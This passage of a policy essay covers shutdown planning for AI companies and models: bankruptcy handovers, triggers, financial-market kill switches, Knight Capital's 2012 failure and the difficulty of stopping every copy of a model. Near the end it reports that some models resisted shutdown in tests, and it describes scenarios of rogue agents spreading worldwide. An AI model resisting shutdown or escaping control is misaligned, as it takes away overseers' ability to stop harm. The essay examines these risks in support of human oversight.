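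For a leading developer, the weights would matter much more, and bankruptcy courts have barely dealt with them. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that the first prominent AI bankruptcy of recent years, by Builder.ai's parent in 2025, centered mostly on allegations of fraud. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), warns that it can be hard to determine what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its product may combine its own code with licensed data, weights and outside services. A plan should list who owns each part and which licenses a successor could take over.

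It should also record where every copy of the weights is, including copies on customers' own computers, and who holds the keys. Officials need two sets of instructions for these copies. If the company has merely run out of money, a buyer must be able to use them by Monday. If the model is dangerous, nobody should be able to run them, although a court may later need an intact copy.

An AI living will should name the people who keep the service running and set aside money to persuade them to stay, because staff are harder to keep than files. In September, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive and offered jobs to 66 of its roughly 86 employees, and Character.AI had only 18 full-time staff left when it filed for bankruptcy, according to 凤凰网's *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Disney's three-year budget for paying and retaining the people it recruited was about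 $180 million, nine times its bid for the technology. The attorneys general noted that the opening bidder's contract required it to hire just one employee, the company's top lawyer.

The handover itself also costs money. Suppose a service costs $20 million a day to run, and worried customers still pay $12 million. A 60-day handover would need:

60 × ($20 million − $12 million) = $480 million

With no insurance fund to draw on, the company would have to keep this money where its other creditors could not claim it.

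Under "shared residual liability," a proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare, the other leading AI developers would cover any damages from a catastrophe that the company responsible could not afford. Riskier companies would pay larger shares. This would help victims, but the money would probably arrive too late to cover immediate running costs such as electricity. Developers could instead use the same formula to pay in advance for handovers. That would also avoid sending rivals a large bill just when investors were losing confidence in the whole industry.

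### Triggers and rehearsals

The plan needs one trigger for running out of money and another for danger. The money trigger is fairly simple. In the example above, the handover should begin while the company still has $480 million in reserve, and preferably somewhat more in case customers leave faster than expected.

Danger is much harder to measure, and the company usually measures it. Perez criticizes existing rules for letting a company judge whether its own system has crossed the threshold. He points out that hospitals and banks often notice failures before the developer does. Under his proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, regulators who received credible evidence from them would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. An AI living will could use the same rule, so that a developer could not block a trigger simply by disagreeing with it.

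Perez also had two AI models classify reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because a system that someone stops early may never cause an incident worth reporting. The figure still suggests that people often fail to act even when the harm is serious enough to report.

The plan should also say who can approve a restart and on what evidence, which no law had specified when Anthropic's Fable 5 returned.

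Developers have promised rehearsals but have not always described them well. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to practicing how it would pause training and restrict access to a model in an emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy's incident procedures a score of 50 percent, partly because the company described what it would develop rather than what it already had.

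A useful rehearsal would move real traffic. In the invented example, the provider could send its 15 critical units to rivals for an hour on a quiet night. Customers would learn which tasks broke, and officials would learn whether the rivals really had the spare capacity. Some customers would refuse to let a rival see their data, but it is better to discover that in a rehearsal than in a real shutdown.

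### Harm that remains after the shutdown

A withdrawn AI system, like a failed bank, may need attention long after it closes, because switching it off does not repair what it has already done (Frimpong, *AI Debris*, 2026). Staff may have forgotten how to do the work themselves. The system's old scores may remain in people's files, and office routines may still assume that it exists. Frimpong also lists lost trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, and people whose losses nobody has put right.

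His best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but that year fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Most of this harm came from how officials treated families while the system was in use, so the case is limited evidence of the dangers of withdrawal, but it shows why a plan needs a way to correct old decisions.

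Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organization would save the system's outputs and decision logs, check its records for contamination, keep an appeals process open, and name a person responsible for whatever remains. He doubts that many organizations would do this voluntarily, because they would be collecting evidence against themselves. Regulators or large customers would have to require it, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation.

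### Are AI companies too big to fail?

A bank is "too big to fail" when a government expects its collapse to do so much damage that it rescues the bank. A large AI company could plausibly reach that position. Many firms depend on the same few models, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that this could threaten the financial system. New Consensus, a think tank, argues that complex financing has also tied AI investment closely to the banks, so a crash could lead to bailouts like those of the past.

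Governments may also want a national champion. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s because it needed the company for trade and administration. He thinks AI developers can overstate how indispensable they are, and that this could damage support for pro-AI policy in general.

The case against a living will for an AI system is that an AI company's most useful assets survive its bankruptcy. The computers still work, and the model gives the same answers whoever owns the shares. Its customers also have less reason than bank depositors to leave all at once. Character.AI failed without a government rescue, but that is weak evidence because few essential services depended on it.

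Both sides are partly right, because a company's service can continue after the company fails. A government should usually be able to let the shareholders lose everything while someone else runs the model. If lenders' losses threatened the banks, it could deal with the banks directly. The argument for a rescue is much stronger when nobody else can run the service, or when the model is dangerous and everyone has to stop using it at once.

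In that situation, what matters is a provider's size relative to its rivals' spare capacity. If rivals had 40 spare units and the substitutes worked, officials could switch off a provider carrying 30 without cutting off any users. Switching off the provider that carries 100 would cut off 60 units of use. To keep a provider from becoming too big to stop, regulators would have to track spare capacity as well as revenue or market share.

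Public ownership could make it even harder to stop an AI system. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, the commentator scenarica criticizes a proposal for the U.S. Treasury to hold shares in a leading AI developer. Any official who stopped the developer's model would also reduce the value of a public asset. A living will could limit this conflict of interest by giving the decision to an agency that isn't responsible for the shares.

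### Can a company promise to shut itself down?

*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a leading developer should close voluntarily to show governments that it takes the risk of extinction seriously, and to show rivals that they might be able to stop together. A skeptical reply predicts that most people would see only a loss-making business with an elaborate excuse. The reply is more persuasive about a struggling company than about a profitable one.

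A company that promised in advance to close if a certain danger appeared would at least answer the charge of making excuses afterwards. But directors can usually change a policy they have adopted. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits it to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. According to Perez, the policy does not cover models already running. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, and they could try to replace directors who planned to close a valuable business. Employees could take what they know to a competitor, much as Character.AI's staff did when Disney made its offers.

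A developer's promise to shut down is stronger if someone else can enforce it. The developer could give an outside custodian one of the keys needed to run its weights, or agree in its customer contracts to pay heavy penalties for ignoring a trigger. Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization. These arrangements give outsiders the power to close the company for a bad reason, so the trigger would have to depend on evidence a court could check. Congress could also protect directors who agree to a closure in good faith, as it already does for bank directors.

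A promise to retire one dangerous model is more believable than a promise to close the whole company. The developer would keep its staff and its income from other models, so its directors would have less reason to break the promise.

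## Can a shutdown procedure work at machine speed?

Bank closures are fast by the standards of courts and governments but slow by the standards of software.

| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A closing team hands a failed bank to its buyer | About 60 hours |
| A court rules on a Title II receivership | At most 24 hours |
| Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdraw $42 billion | A few hours |
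| Faulty software at the stockbroker Knight Capital makes trades that cost it over $460 million | 45 minutes |
| The same software makes about 1,500 trades | One second |

No official can hold a hearing or find a buyer in a second. At that speed, people have to decide in advance what should trigger a stop, and machines have to carry it out. Stock markets already work this way, so they are a better guide than banks to stopping a system this fast.

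### The weekend pause

Closing a bank on a Friday works partly because little money moves over the weekend. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's service for large payments between banks, closes at 7 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and reopens at 9 p.m. on Sunday. For those 50 hours, large depositors can't use it to move their money.

This pause is getting shorter. The Federal Reserve (2025) plans to open Fedwire on Sundays from 2028 or 2029, which would cut the weekend gap to 26 hours. It may later open the service every day, with a two-hour break each night. It is keeping Fedwire closed on Saturdays for now, partly so that banks can maintain their computers and partly because a weekend closure gives people a "helpful pause" when markets are under stress. Its FedNow service for smaller payments already runs around the clock, and in November 2025 the limit per payment rose from $1 million to $10 million.

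The Payments Risk Committee's *Expansion of Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service Operating Hours* (2024), a letter from a group of large banks, warns that longer hours for these payment systems could speed up withdrawals during a run. The markets where banks borrow against their securities would still close on weekends, so a bank could lose deposits while having few ways to raise cash. The Federal Reserve is considering whether to offer emergency loans on more days.

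A widely used AI service does not close for the weekend. Hospitals and factories may need it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and an AI agent can work through the night without anyone watching. The lack of a break matters little when a model is safe and a buyer can keep it running, but a dangerous model can keep doing harm while officials decide what to do.

### Brakes in the stock market

In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. These brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order looks like a mistake or would take the broker or a customer over a preset limit.

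Suppose a customer has used $48 million of a $50 million limit. If the customer's software sends an order for another $5 million, the broker's computer rejects it. Nobody has to notice the problem or decide what to do, because someone chose the limit beforehand. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The European Union also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of the EU rules reproduced in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately on every exchange it uses. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a firm with several systems can use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single button, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders or any group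 of them.

The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. Anthropic could not be this selective in June 2026, when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

Exchanges have a kill switch of their own. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't cancel them itself and asks for help, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. The exchange's switch is useful because a firm in trouble may have lost control of its systems. National supervisors have checked firms' controls in different ways, and ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to make their approach more consistent. The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

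American exchanges can also stop the whole market. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three triggers, based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day.

The 7 percent trigger stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) reports that more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading on time, and that all of them were trading again within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them. The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive,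 but saw no sign that the halts had done harm.

Even a network that had prepared for these halts let some trades through. An exchange can cancel a trade afterwards, but nobody can take back a secret that an AI agent has published. An AI brake would therefore have to work before the agent acts, as the market access rule does for trades.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part.

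The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that program on. When orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old program.

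The old program was meant to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Closing these positions cost it over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

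Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or keep up with the trading.

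Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running the old program too.

The SEC found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving this system with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that would automatically block orders. Knight had also given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For AI, the lack of guidance may matter most, because engineers naturally want to understand a problem before they switch anything off. Knight's engineers would have saved the firm a lot of money by disconnecting the system before looking for the fault.

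The market access rule had already applied to Knight for a year, and its chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. The company knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some strategies. In October 2011, staff left test data in a live system after a weekend disaster rehearsal, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A law that requires a shutdown mechanism is therefore not enough unless someone outside the company tests the mechanism, and the test itself must be done carefully.

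### Stopping first, ending later

None of these tools closes a company. The legal case over Knight's 45-minute fault took more than 14 months. In October 2013 the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which was the first brought under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). By then, investors had rescued Knight from bankruptcy and it had merged with another trading firm, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* (2013).

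This division of labor makes sense because a machine can detect that a program has passed a limit but can't judge whether the company deserves to survive. A mistaken 15-minute halt usually does little harm, so ordering one needs less justification than putting a firm into receivership.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar brakes for AI agents that trade and negotiate with one another. They would apply automatically and become stricter as the danger grows. The mildest would make transactions more expensive for unusually fast agents or limit how many requests they could send. The strictest would pause all nonessential agent activity. Possible triggers include a sudden jump in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources. Full activity could resume only after an analysis of what had gone wrong and, if necessary, steps to contain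 it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market. The delay would serve the same purpose as the weekend in a bank closure, but would be much shorter. Ten seconds would be plenty for automatic checks but of little use to a human supervisor. Longer delays would suit large or irreversible actions better than routine ones, because they would make agents less useful.

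These proposals still lack detail. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, finds that researchers often mention kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce. It argues that the switch should sit outside the model's reasoning. Otherwise, a fault in the model could also disable the switch.

### How sure should officials be before they stop a system?

Officials will rarely know that a system is dangerous. They can stop it now and risk disrupting a harmless service, or wait for a review and risk harm in the meantime. They can use a simple rule to compare these risks.

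Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm avoided by stopping it now rather than after the review, and let *C* be the cost of stopping it by mistake. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the mistake happens only if the system is safe. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as:

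*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a mistaken stop costs 1 and the harm avoided is 9, officials should stop the system when the chance of danger is above 1/10, or 10 percent. Now suppose they can make the stop easier to reverse, for example by keeping the weights ready to restart, and this halves the cost of a mistake:

0.5 / (0.5 + 9) ≈ 5.3%

Officials can then act on weaker evidence.

Deletion, by contrast, prevents little further harm once officials have stopped a system and secured its copies. If a mistaken deletion would do nine times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, officials should be more than 90 percent sure before deleting the system. The same rule can therefore justify stopping a system on suspicion but refusing to delete it without strong proof.

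A faster review reduces the harm from waiting and shortens a mistaken outage. If the damage from each mistake falls by two-thirds, the threshold still stays at 10 percent.

If officials following this rule stopped ten systems that each had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, on average nine would be safe. The officials would look incompetent even though they had applied the rule correctly. A government that wants its officials to act early has to accept many false alarms, and should probably compensate the companies and users affected.

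The rule also assumes that someone can estimate *p*, which nobody can do from scratch in a few seconds. Officials would have to turn the rule into triggers that a machine can measure, and those triggers can be set at the wrong level. When American exchanges first used their market-wide halt, in October 1997, the trigger was a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones share index. Share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5 percent set it off. Regulators switched to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10 percent. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the market fell 9 percent and rebounded without setting off a halt, and regulators later lowered the trigger to 7 percent. AI systems change much faster than stock markets, so their triggers would need more frequent review.

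### Owning a system is not the same as controlling it

A bank's receiver mostly needs legal title, meaning recognized ownership. Most of a bank's wealth consists of entries in records, such as loans and balances at other banks, and the people who keep those records follow the law. If the old chief executive tries to send a payment after the receiver takes over, other banks have no reason to honor it.

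A computer program keeps running regardless of who holds legal title to it. If a court made a receiver the owner of a model's weights at 5 p.m., every computer running the model at 4:59 would still be running it at 5:01. Someone would have to stop it on each of those computers, or cut off their power or network connections.

This is manageable if one cooperative company runs the model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's order. But even an ordinary service can't be shut off at a single point, because models like Claude and ChatGPT run across several data centers, according to Vox. Even a willing owner can struggle to stop its own software, as Knight did with only eight servers.

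Copies outside the company's control, such as the Pentagon's copies of Claude, are harder to stop. If a developer has released a model's weights openly, anyone may have downloaded them, and an order to the developer would not stop those copies. Officials could order large cloud companies in their own country to stop running the model, which might end most of its use there. They would probably miss people running it on their own machines and would have no direct power over a company abroad.

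The system itself might also resist being shut down. Some leading models have done so in tests, although Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the evidence is too limited to show that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. A shutdown plan should not depend on the model's cooperation, since off switches at the data center cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

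Finding out what to stop can take longer than stopping it. In a crisis exercise run by the research organization RAND, participants advised the US president on a cyberattack. They didn't learn until about a week later, in the game's timeline, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems around the world. The organizers chose that delay, so it isn't a forecast. But investigators often need time to trace a cyberattack, and an automatic trigger doesn't help if nobody knows which system to connect it to.

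If an AI system had already spread that widely, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025) examines three: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and releasing specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. By the rule above, officials would need very strong evidence to use either of the first two, because a mistake would do enormous damage. If shutting down the internet by mistake would do as much damage as the AI system would, officials would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the danger was real. They would also need good reason to think that the shutdown would work.

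It would be far cheaper to arrange in advance for the companies that host AI models to stop them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when agents from several organizations work together, no single organization can reach the whole system, so some controls have to cover all the organizations involved. Stock exchanges had solved a version of this problem by March 2020. Before each halt began, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, using a contact list drawn up beforehand, and kept the line open until every stock was trading again. AI hosts could set up a similar call and test it regularly. Foreign hosts would have to agree to join, and the people most likely to misuse a dangerous model would be the least likely to agree.
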